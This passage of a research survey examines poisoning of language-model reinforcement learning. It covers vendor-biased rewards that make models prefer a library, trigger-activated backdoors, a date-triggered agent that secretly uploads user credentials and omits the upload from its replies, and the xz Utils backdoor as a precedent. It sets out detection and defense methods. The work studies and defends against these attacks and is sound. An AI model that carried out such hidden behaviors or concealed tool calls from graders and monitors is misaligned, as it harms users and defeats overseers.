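A model's preference for turkeys is harmless, and a preference for one company's cloud service mainly costs users money and takes business from competitors. Zhang and colleagues began their study after one of them asked Gemini to fix some code and it replaced an open-source speech tool with a paid Google service. The switch could have raised the project's costs or broken an employer's rules, but it did not make the program unsafe.

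The party that benefits may also be able to change the preferred product later. An attacker who controls library B could keep it clean while developers train and test the model, then publish a harmful version. Programs that install the latest version automatically would receive it without anyone editing their code. Suppose a model writes a million programs that need a library of this kind. If it chose B at the original rate of 1%, 10,000 of them would use B. If poisoning raised the rate to 50%, 500,000 would, and one malicious update could reach a large share of these. Programs fixed to an earlier version would be safe until somebody updated them.

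A web link carries a similar risk, because whoever owns the address can change the page after the model has learned to recommend it. Shu and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their method to send users to a chosen website or to make a coding model refer to malicious scripts, but they did not test the attack on code. The closest result for libraries is still from Blagoev and colleagues, whose attacker supplied the poisoned rollouts directly.

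Promoting a library can also be dangerous when no attacker controls its code. Zhang and colleagues point out that when models favor a few providers, any vulnerability in those providers' software reaches more programs. An attacker who knows of an unpublished flaw in a legitimate library could therefore gain by promoting it, and an investigation of the library's owners would find nothing suspicious.

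## Side behaviors that appear only on a trigger

A developer who counts how often a model's programs use each library can notice a model that favors library B everywhere, but the count hardly changes if the preference depends on a trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000 and the poisoned model always uses B on those prompts. B's overall share rises only from 1% to 1.01%. A standard statistical test would need about 16 million programs each from the poisoned model and a clean one to detect that rise four times out of five, and the graders' verdicts don't change.

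The vendor can train such a habit by giving the bonus for B only on tasks that contain the trigger. B gets no bonus on any other task, including those from other vendors. The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger must also appear in real use. The attacker can insert a rare string where the model will read it, or choose something that users' prompts already contain, as Tran and colleagues did with code formatting.

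Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared these two options in agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. All later training was clean and ended with GRPO using an unpoisoned grader. With an ordinary trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 91.3% of triggered prompts before GRPO and 92.7% after it. With a rare string, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. On ordinary test prompts, the poisoned models issued the command in 0.0% of attempts, and they handled command-line tasks about as well as unpoisoned models. As in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, training with clean rewards left the backdoor in place. The ordinary trigger worked far better than the rare string, but it is also more likely to appear by chance in a developer's own tests.

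### A backdoor planted through prompts alone

Those models had acquired the backdoor before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues planted one during RLVR, so their result counts against the claim that GRPO is robust by construction. They changed only some of the training prompts, not the grader. Each poisoned prompt contained the trigger, a harmful request, and a task with a checkable answer. When the policy refused the request, its response also ended without the task's answer and earned no reward, but when it complied and then solved the task, it earned the full reward.

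Safety training makes harmful responses rare but does not eliminate them, so repeated sampling produces some that GRPO can reinforce. The researchers tried candidate prompts on several open models and kept those with the most mixed outcomes, so they did not need access to the model they were attacking. Without this selection, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 42.6%.

They added 200 poisoned prompts to each of three training sets, which held about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. The poisoned prompts made up 1.5 to 2.5% of the data. They trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The safety score is higher when a model refuses harmful requests and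 answers harmless ones, and it is measured on prompts without the trigger.

| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Attack success rate | Safety score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 35.0% | 61.1% |
| After clean training | 15.6% | 33.5% | 64.7% |
| After poisoned training | 67.1% | 33.2% | 65.0% |

The attack succeeded on 60.5 to 76.3% of triggered requests across the 15 combinations of model and task. The average was 69%, slightly below the 73% in the paper's abstract. Poisoned and clean training differed by at most 1.4 percentage points in task accuracy and 0.6 points in the safety score. A developer would also have little reason to expect a safety problem, since *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that ordinary RLVR leaves a model's safeguards intact.

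The attack success rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues counted a success if any of eight responses to a request was harmful. Averaged over responses, the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score rose from 0.05 to 0.35. Before any training, adding the trigger raised that model's average attack success rate on three benchmarks from about 14% to 23%. The 14% figure matches the "before training" row in the table, so that row may leave the trigger out. If it does, poisoned training added about 44 points to the rate, not 53.

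The researchers also compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised training in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Supervised training needed only about 50 examples to reach a similar success rate, but its backdoor carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of harmful task, such as writing malicious code. With 200 examples each, the supervised backdoor worked on 38.9% of these and the RLVR backdoor on 81.9%. Supervised training also lowered the safety score by 8.1 points, compared with 1.5 for RLVR. Two defenses designed for backdoors cut the supervised backdoor's success rate to below 30%, while the RLVR backdoor's stayed at 57% or higher. Guo and colleagues suggest that supervised training made the model memorize particular responses, whereas reinforcement learning amplified many kinds of harmful response the model could already produce.

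### What a grader for harm would catch

Graders that check only correctness miss this poison, but a grader that checks for harm can catch it, because the harmful request in the prompt and the harmful answer next to the solution are both in plain text. Checking for harm is also practical. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes GRPO training in which one reward comes from a safety model and the reward for mathematics comes from a comparison with the known answer.

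If the developer had required a pass from both kinds of grader on every prompt, compliant responses would have failed the harm grader and refusals would have failed the correctness grader. A group in which every rollout scored zero would have given GRPO no training signal. Only a response that solved the task while declining the harmful request could have earned a reward, so training might even have strengthened refusals.

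A developer may see no reason to check mathematics answers for harm. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes pairing each RLVR prompt with a task-specific grader. In such a system, a poisoned mathematics problem might never reach a harm grader.

Reading the purchased prompts would also have worked, since a random sample of 100 from the mathematics set had a 92% chance of including at least one of the 200 poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues concede that their trigger is long and therefore easier to detect than the short ones used in supervised attacks. They also say that their method is so far limited to making a model answer harmful requests in general. Their experiment shows that RLVR with an uncorrupted grader can plant a triggered behavior, but the behavior they planted was conspicuous. They did not test this kind of attack with something like a triggered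 preference for library B, which would also pass a harm grader.

### A tool call that the reply never mentions

A harm grader that reads only the model's replies can miss behavior that happens elsewhere. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that respond to a trigger by making an extra tool call, which is a command that the agent's software carries out. The trigger is the date, which this software supplies. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the agent still does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply describes only the requested work. This attacker trains the whole model and publishes its weights, so it has much more control than a vendor of environments.

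The first training stage was supervised and used 3,181 clean conversations and a poisoned copy of each, which differed only in the date and the added call. The poisoned copies kept the replies from the clean conversations, so the model learned to leave out the upload without being rewarded for doing so. The original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. An optional second stage used GRPO, rewarding the hidden call on triggered prompts and penalizing it on others.

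| Qwen3-8B | Correct tool call, no trigger | Hidden call, trigger present | Hidden call, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean supervised training | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned supervised training | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Same, then GRPO with a KL penalty | 89.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Same, then GRPO without one | 89.7% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

None of the poisoned models' replies in this test mentioned the hidden call. GRPO made almost no difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could have planted the call by itself. It does show that a grader may see little of a triggered behavior. On a coding task, the upload would leave the finished program unchanged, so tests would pass and a judge reading the reply would find nothing wrong. To catch the upload, a grader would have to read the log of tool calls. The agents that Syros and colleagues poisoned also kept their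 harmful command out of the final reply, but acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning. The attack almost stopped working when the researchers left these acknowledgments out of the training examples, so the effective version left evidence that a grader could have found by reading the reasoning.

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter version 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but often worked with about 1,000 or more. Guo and colleagues found that 200 prompts worked about equally well in small and large training sets. Adding clean data therefore does not dilute this kind of poison, and may help hide it. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared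 with only 7 of 27 when they did. A developer who mixes a poisoned environment with many clean ones might therefore help confine the behavior to its trigger, although this evidence comes from supervised training.

### How often a random sample meets the trigger

If a trigger appears in a share f of all prompts, a random sample of n prompts contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

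If a fraction f of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that n random prompts include at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n, so a developer needs about 3/f prompts for a 95% chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a formula of the same form for the chance of at least one failure. They note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day.

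| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 test prompts include it | Test prompts needed for a 95% chance | Triggered prompts per billion in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million | 1,000 |

When a prompt activates the trigger, the developer detects the behavior only if the model shows it and they recognize it. If the model shows the behavior on 35% of triggered prompts, the 30,000 prompts in the table rise to about 86,000. For SilentCall, no number of prompts would be enough if the developer read only the replies. With library B, one triggered program that uses B would prove nothing, since an unpoisoned model sometimes uses B too.

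The formula also assumes that test prompts resemble the prompts in later use. A date trigger breaks this assumption because it appears in no prompt before the chosen year and in every prompt afterwards. A rare string known only to the attacker may never occur in a test. In both cases the developer has to vary the model's context, since more prompts of the usual kind would not help.

Jones and colleagues predict failures too rare to appear in testing. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behavior, even if the behavior never occurs, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method works if the risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next. With a backdoor, the risk can jump when the trigger appears, so tests on prompts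 without the trigger may not reveal it.

### Finding the behavior without its trigger

Triggers do not confine a behavior perfectly. Pallakonda and colleagues sampled from their poisoned models at a very high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, and the hidden call appeared on 2.1 to 4.1% of untriggered prompts. The cleanly trained models never made the call in 12,000 attempts, which puts their rate below 0.025% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2%, a developer would need about 150 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the call. If the call appeared only with a trigger found in one of every 10,000 prompts, the same chance would require about 30,000. But the researchers knew which command to look for. A developer who didn't know the command would need another way to recognize a suspicious call, and the researchers did not test one in this setting.

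By one measure, the weights of the poisoned models moved 1.25 and 1.95 times as far from the original as those of clean models given the same amount of training. A defender can make this comparison only by training a clean model with the same recipe. Four standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones, because the tests measure average behavior.

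Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorized poisoned examples from a model and searches them for recurring strings. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models. It may miss triggers that depend on context, and in theory some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

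The last method that Pallakonda and colleagues tried requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor access to the model's weights. A small classifier screens each tool call before it runs and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. This monitor caught every hidden upload, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, and added about half a second per call on average. All the malicious calls carried the same command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch others. The monitor also depends on the action being dangerous in itself, so it is unlikely to stop an agent from installing library B.

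## The xz Utils backdoor as a precedent

Researchers built all the poisoned models described so far, but in ordinary software, a real attacker's malicious code has passed several independent checks. In February 2024, an attacker added a backdoor to xz Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in.

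### From first patch to release

Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless first patch in October 2021, then more useful work. In spring 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints never appeared anywhere else, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's public repository directly.

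Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified Jia Tan's contributions line by line and found more documentation and translation than code. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the repository) were malicious, all in 2024. Przymus and Durieux concluded that the rest of the record is very hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

Jia Tan added the disguised backdoor on February 23, 2024, released version 5.6.0 the next day, and followed it with 5.6.1 on March 9. The target was OpenSSH, the service that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify it to load xz's library, liblzma. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a login key. If the login came from someone with the attacker's private key, a trigger that no tester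 could have guessed, the server would run whatever command came with the login.

### What each check examined

The change passed four kinds of checks before it reached users of early distribution versions.

| Check | What it examined | Where the malicious part lay |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer review | Changes in the public repository | In binary test files and in a build script found only in the release archive |
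| Test suite | How xz handled each test file | In disguised code inside two of those files |
| Automated fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors in a special test build | In code that this build left out |
| Distribution packaging | Whether the official release built and worked | Inside that official release |

A reviewer could not read the test files as source code and had little reason to find them odd. Compression projects keep many damaged and unusual files for testing, and the project's notes already explained that many of them were made by hand. The files were also harmless by themselves. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), the project's own statement, explains that the code that activated them was never in the repository. Jia Tan had put it in the release archive, the package of source files that distributions download.

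The test suite used the two files that hid the backdoor. The test script picks up every file in the directory, so it ran a decompression test on them, but such a test isn't designed to detect a program hidden in the data. Andres Freund, the database developer who discovered the backdoor, wrote in his first report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that no test used the files. Collin's later review of the commits, on the project's site Tukaani, corrects this.

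Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Jia Tan kept OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, from testing the backdoor. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a feature that lets the library choose between versions of a function at startup, which the backdoor later used to run its own code. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn this feature off, citing a technical incompatibility. The code that installed the backdoor skipped any build with the feature turned off. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot labeled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz with a history of contributions, and that a person quickly approved it.

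The archive that packagers used contained the malicious build script, but a difference between the archive and the repository was not suspicious in itself. Maintainers often add generated build files and documentation to an archive to make packaging easier. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates directly from the repository. Jones (2024), who worked on the Fedora package at Red Hat, thought it very unlikely that even days of inspecting the archive would have revealed the problem.

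### How Freund found it

In early March, Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, did report faults in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions, caused by a bug in the backdoor. Jones recounts that the packagers told Jia Tan, who released 5.6.1 with a fix. According to Cox, Jia Tan first published a change that only looked like the fix, then made the real repair by replacing the two disguised test files. Fedora 40's packagers had worked around the errors by turning off the startup feature, which also happened to disable the backdoor.

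Freund found the backdoor by accident while testing the speed of a new feature in PostgreSQL, a database. The difference he was measuring was so small that he needed his computer to be otherwise idle, as he told Microsoft's security podcast (2024). He noticed that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the attempts failed immediately because of wrong usernames. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the extra time to liblzma and remembered an odd Valgrind error from his database tests a few weeks earlier. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

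None of the four checks measured how long a login took. Freund published his warning on March 29, when the affected versions were mostly limited to pre-release distributions.

### What might have caught it earlier

One proposal is to restrict which files each stage of a build may read. Compiling a program should not normally require its test files, but the xz backdoor depended on reading them. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) presents Foreman, a 177-line tool that records which files each stage reads and compares them with a list of permissions. During a build of the compromised version of xz, Foreman flagged exactly the two malicious files.

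Pappas and Gazzillo wrote the rule by hand, years after the attack, and tested it on this one case. They note that the same rule would have produced dozens of false alarms if applied to the earlier configuration stage, because that stage reads test files. An attacker who knew the rule could try hiding the code in a file that the compiler is allowed to read.

Another proposal is to compare releases with the repository. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), Malka explains that comparing the files directly would flag many honest releases, and suggests instead building the program from both the release archive and the repository and comparing the results. These should be identical if the extra files in the archive don't affect the program. The build must be reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same program, as it does for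 xz.

The comparison would also have to happen where the backdoor was active. Freund found that the malicious script acted only during a Debian or RPM package build, probably to make it harder to investigate. Malka works on NixOS, a distribution that uses neither format, so the two builds might have matched there.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, compare versions by their behavior instead. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes a new version for ten minutes and records which kinds of requests it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not produce on the same input.

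Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on 13 backdoored commits and 83% of runs on 50 backdoored releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on safe commits and 4.3% of runs on safe releases. Both conditions were necessary, because a version of Lily that flagged all new behavior raised false alarms in 58% of runs on safe releases.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested one kind of adaptive attacker, who adds 100 inputs that activate the backdoor to the examples Lily uses to learn normal behavior. Detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms on safe releases to 18%.

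Lily would probably not have caught the xz backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues did not test it on xz, but they cite xz's cryptographic check as a technique that resists fuzzing. A fuzzer has almost no chance of producing a command that matches the attacker's key. They suggest the attacker may have disabled fuzzing anyway because its reports show which code the inputs never reach, and a large unreached area could have drawn attention.

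Language models can also look for malicious changes in the compiled program, so the check doesn't depend on where the source came from. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025), a model summarizes each function that an update added, changed or removed and scores how sensitive its behavior is. A model then reads the summaries of the highest-scoring functions and judges whether the update is malicious. With GPT-5 mini, the best setting detected 64% of malicious updates to six open-source programs, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

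The 98% figure would be much lower in practice, because three quarters of the updates in this test were malicious. It corresponds to about four false alarms on 98 clean updates. If only one update in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 60 false alarms for every attack caught.

Udeshi and colleagues also tried the method on xz, where 79 functions differed between a clean version and 5.6.0. GPT-5 judged the update malicious from both its own summaries and GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini judged the update malicious from GPT-5's summaries but harmless from its own. Both models had ranked malicious functions among the five most sensitive, so the smaller model had found the relevant code but misjudged it. The test may overstate the models' ability, since they could have learned about this famous attack during training.

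### How far the comparison with poisoned rewards holds

The checks on xz resemble redundant graders. A test could correctly show that xz handled a file as expected, just as a unit test can correctly show that a program using library B works. More tests of the same kind would have given the same result. Both attacks can also use material that reviewers seldom examine closely, such as the test data in xz or the supporting files in a purchased environment.

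The backdoor in xz was much easier to remove than a trained behavior would be. Debian went back to an older version within a day. Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's work, identified the eight malicious commits, and published a clean release two months later. A trained preference for library B is spread through weights that the model also uses for other things, so there is no file or commit to remove. A developer who saved a copy of the model before the poisoned training can return to it, but loses everything the model has learned since.

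Anyone can also check a reproducible program by rebuilding it. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes the goal as an "independently-verifiable path from source to binary code". Large models rarely have such a path, because the random seed alone can change a model's behavior, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Even if the training were repeated exactly, it would reproduce the poison if it used the same environment. Lins and colleagues make the same point about xz, where a reproducible build from the malicious archive would have produced the backdoor again.

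Malka's method suggests a better test: train one model with the suspect environment and one without it. The two models would differ for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, so the developer would have to compare how often each model shows a behavior instead of looking for an exact match. The developer would also have to pay for a second training run.

Rebuilding ordinary software from clean source code does not always remove a backdoor either. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a tampered build tool that inserts itself into later versions of the same tool, even when their source code is clean. A poisoned starting model presents a similar problem. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining survived later training on clean data.

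Freund's discovery would also be hard to repeat with a poisoned model. The xz backdoor slowed logins because it had to search the server's memory, but a model needs no noticeable extra time to choose B. Freund could inspect the library on his own computer, whereas people who use a commercial model usually can't see its weights or training environments. A preference for B might also have an innocent explanation, unlike hidden code that takes over a login service. Finding such a preference would probably require deliberately monitoring features that the graders ignore.

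The xz attack relied on both people's trust and gaps in the checks. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning that trust, helped by accounts that pressured a tired volunteer. A vendor, by contrast, can get its tasks into a lab's training by selling them. The vendor has a contract and a legal identity to lose, but Lins and colleagues consider such deterrents weak for employees, because a careful attacker can always make sabotage look like a mistake.

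Jia Tan also had powers that a vendor usually lacks, including control over releases and what the fuzzer tested. Better checks might therefore have failed too. The Valgrind warning, for example, went to Jia Tan, who explained it away. A lab could make the same mistake by asking a vendor why the vendor's grader disagrees with the lab's. Someone independent of the vendor should investigate first.

Arch Linux responded to the discovery by building xz from the repository instead of the release archive, so extra files in the archive could no longer affect the build. Developers of language models can sometimes close a gap in verification similarly, by restricting which aspects of its outputs a policy can vary.

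## Removing choices that no grader checks

A developer can take a choice away from an attacker by hiding it from the vendor's grader or by forbidding it. To hide a choice, the developer normalizes each output, rewriting it in a standard form before the grader sees it. The vendor then can't give a bonus for that choice, but the model can still vary it. To forbid a choice, the developer accepts only outputs that the model already wrote in an approved (canonical) form and gives no reward for any others.

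### Normalizing outputs before grading

Write N(y) for the normalized version of an output y, and g for the vendor's grader. The reward is then

r(y) = g(N(y)).

If two programs differ only in features that N removes, N turns them into the same text, so g must treat them alike. This holds however the vendor writes g, provided the grader has no other access to those features. A grading script that runs alongside the program could open the original file, so the developer has to isolate the script, much as some proposals after the xz attack would isolate the stages of a build.

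*Style, Not Self* (2026), which examines how language models recognize who wrote a piece of code, describes a normalizer for Python. It deletes comments and type annotations, gives local variables neutral names, and reprints the program in standard formatting. It keeps text strings, the function names that the tests call, and the names of imported libraries. The choice between A and B in the sales program would therefore remain visible, and the vendor could still reward B. Normalizers can also damage programs. An earlier version of this one broke some import statements, which could make a correct program fail in training.

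The developer could go further by withholding the code, running the program itself and sending the vendor's grader only the monthly totals. Both libraries produce the same totals, so the grader could not give a bonus for B. Mathematics graders often work this way already. *SuperRL* (2025) describes converting answers to a standard form before comparing them, so that 2x + 4 and 4 + 2x earn the same reward. This also prevents some correct answers from being rejected because of their notation. But a grader that scores speed or tidy code needs more than the totals, and the vendor can attach a bonus to anything its grader receives.

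Features hidden from the grader can still drift, as the choice of quotation mark did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Normalization prevents the grader from rewarding them directly, but GRPO still reinforces any feature that regularly appears in successful responses.

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a normalizer's effect depends heavily on which features it covers. The researchers poisoned training data, not rewards. Their triggers replaced a common way of writing some code with a rare equivalent. With 5% of the data poisoned, one attack on a small code model succeeded 89.1% of the time. Rewriting all the code with a different version of the same construct reduced the rate to 7.2%, but standardizing an unrelated construct left it at 89.0%.

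A developer who doesn't know which construct is the trigger could ask a language model to rewrite everything in a standard style. In tests by Ye and colleagues, ten models removed 48 to 77% of these triggers, compared with 78 to 100% of cruder ones based on odd names or useless code. Paraphrasing serves the same purpose for ordinary prose, but attackers have found ways past it too.

### Requiring a fixed format or an approved library

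Requiring a canonical form shrinks the acceptance set. If the developer approves only library A for reading order files, a program that uses library B gets no reward, and GRPO makes B less likely. The developer doesn't have to suspect B, because the approved list excludes every other library.

The rejection has to cancel the program's whole reward, including any bonus. Suppose the developer cancels only the points for correctness and leaves the vendor's 0.01 bonus. In a group of eight where the other seven programs fail, the rejected program with B would earn 0.01 and the others 0. GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct solution.

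Developers can also enforce a list while the model writes. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to stop models from recommending packages that don't exist, since an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. When the model writes an installation command, the software blocks any next token that can't lead to a name on a list. The share of invalid names fell to zero for all five models tested, and responses took 7 to 28% longer.

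Scores on HumanEval did not change, but this is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because the method acts only on installation commands and HumanEval tests short functions. Because B is a real package, the public registry would also allow it, so the developer would need its own shorter list. Liu and colleagues tested only commands in chat responses, not configuration files or whole coding projects. If the vendor has already installed B in the environment, an installation command might not be needed, so a check for B should read the program's imports.

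Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier studies had counted Python's built-in modules as invented packages because the public registry doesn't list them. This inflated the measured error rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. The same mistake in a training reward would penalize correct programs.

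An approved list can also leave a model without a suitable library. Djire and colleagues score recommendations on both validity and relevance to the task, so a model that recommends nothing scores zero. They did not test approved lists, but a developer could use such a score to find tasks for which a list is too short.

Fixed answer formats can make models less accurate. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that most open-weight models became less accurate when asked for structured output, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may produce a valid structure containing a wrong answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that blocking invalid tokens does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. These findings are compatible because *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss to the request for a format, not to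 the blocking. Letting the model reason freely before it writes the structured answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Rewarding the smallest edit

Nobody can list every approved program, but for repairs a developer can ask the model to change as little as possible. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function that needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and data conversions. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix, and most of the added lines did things the tests didn't check.

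The researchers inserted small faults into programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix them. The reward was −0.2 for a failed repair and 0.1 minus the excess edit for a successful one. The excess edit is the share of the code changed beyond what the smallest repair required. If needlessly replacing A with B changed more than 1% of a function's tokens, the penalty would exceed a 0.01 bonus.

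Training on correctness alone gave a 73.5% success rate on new kinds of fault, with an average excess edit of 0.189. Adding the edit penalty raised success to 78.2% and cut the excess to 0.050. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, barely changed, from 32.6% to 33.2%. But the training tasks suited this method because every fault had a small repair. On real Java bugs, the trained model made smaller edits but fixed slightly fewer bugs, 7.0%, down from 7.4% before training.

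Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, saw edits grow during ordinary GRPO, so they added a penalty based on comparing the edit sizes of the correct repairs in a group. The penalty applies only when enough of the group succeeds, so that the model doesn't learn to make small edits instead of fixing the bug. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A precise repair passes the tests and changes no more than the reference repair does.

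| Training | Python: all correct repairs | Python: precise repairs | Verilog: all correct repairs | Verilog: precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| GRPO with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Correctness-only training on Verilog therefore produced more working repairs but far fewer precise ones, which gave an attacker more room to add something. The penalty reversed the loss of precision without lowering first-attempt success. But it reduced variety in a smaller model, which fixed 81.1% of the Python programs within ten attempts, compared with 88.4% after ordinary GRPO and 86.5% before training. In one test on the larger model, a stronger penalty that applied more often lowered first-attempt success on Python to 85.1%, below the untrained model.

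Keeping edits small can also make code less secure. Among 530 successful but heavily over-edited repairs, Zhu and colleagues found that 64.2% added broad input checks or fallbacks. Most of these additions were probably unnecessary, but missing input checks are a common cause of vulnerabilities. A reward for brevity could therefore train a model to omit a needed check, even without poisoning.

### SecCoderX

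*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser limit to programs written from scratch. Its method, SecCoderX, uses the original model's answer to each prompt as a reference. A program earns 1 point if its line count is between 30% below and 50% above the reference's, and loses 2 points if it is far outside that range. The range allows more growth than shrinkage because most security fixes add code. A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the program's syntax tree matches the reference's.

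The main reward is 2 points when a separately trained model judges the program secure. SecCoderX also multiplies this reward by the length score and by one plus the similarity score, and adds the product to the total. With correct formatting, a secure program of acceptable length earns a total of 6 to 8 points, depending on its structure. An insecure program of the same length earns 2. A secure program that is far too long or too short gets between −3 and −7, so the policy can't earn a high reward with an empty file.

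The table gives averages over two security benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. ProSec and SafeCoder are earlier security training methods. The combined score weights each secure program by how well it works.

| Model | Secure | Functionality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

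SecCoderX improved security with little loss of functionality, although a language model judged functionality on one benchmark. Removing the length score lowered the share of secure programs by 5.7 points. Removing the structure score lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised the share of secure programs by 2.0 points. Staying close to the reference therefore preserved working code but may have ruled out some security fixes.

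The researchers did not test SecCoderX against an attacker. It would penalize a poisoned reward's effects only if they changed the program's length or structure. For a secure program of acceptable length, a 0.01 drop in similarity lowers the reward by 0.02 points, which outweighs a 0.01 bonus. But the comparison ignores names, so replacing A with B does not lower the reward if programs call both in the same way.

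### What survives both defenses

Some harmful choices remain even when a repair must be the smallest possible edit. If the repair has to add a database query, building it by joining strings takes about as much code as parameterizing it, and neither needs an unapproved library. A formatter would not convert one version into the other, so a vendor's grader could still reward the joined one. An insecure encryption mode can also take no more code than a secure one. A rule against joined queries would remove that choice, but someone has to write a rule for each such danger, as with static analyzers.

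Neither defense reliably works against a task that the model can solve only with the unwanted behavior. If only B can read the order file, normalization doesn't help, because programs that use A really do fail. An approved list without B would make every attempt fail, so the model would learn nothing from the task. The developer might then add B to the list to make the task usable.

The backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted presents the same difficulty. A normalizer could hide the harmful text from the grader, but refusals would still contain no answer to the task, so the reward would favor compliance.

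### When the standard form is itself the problem

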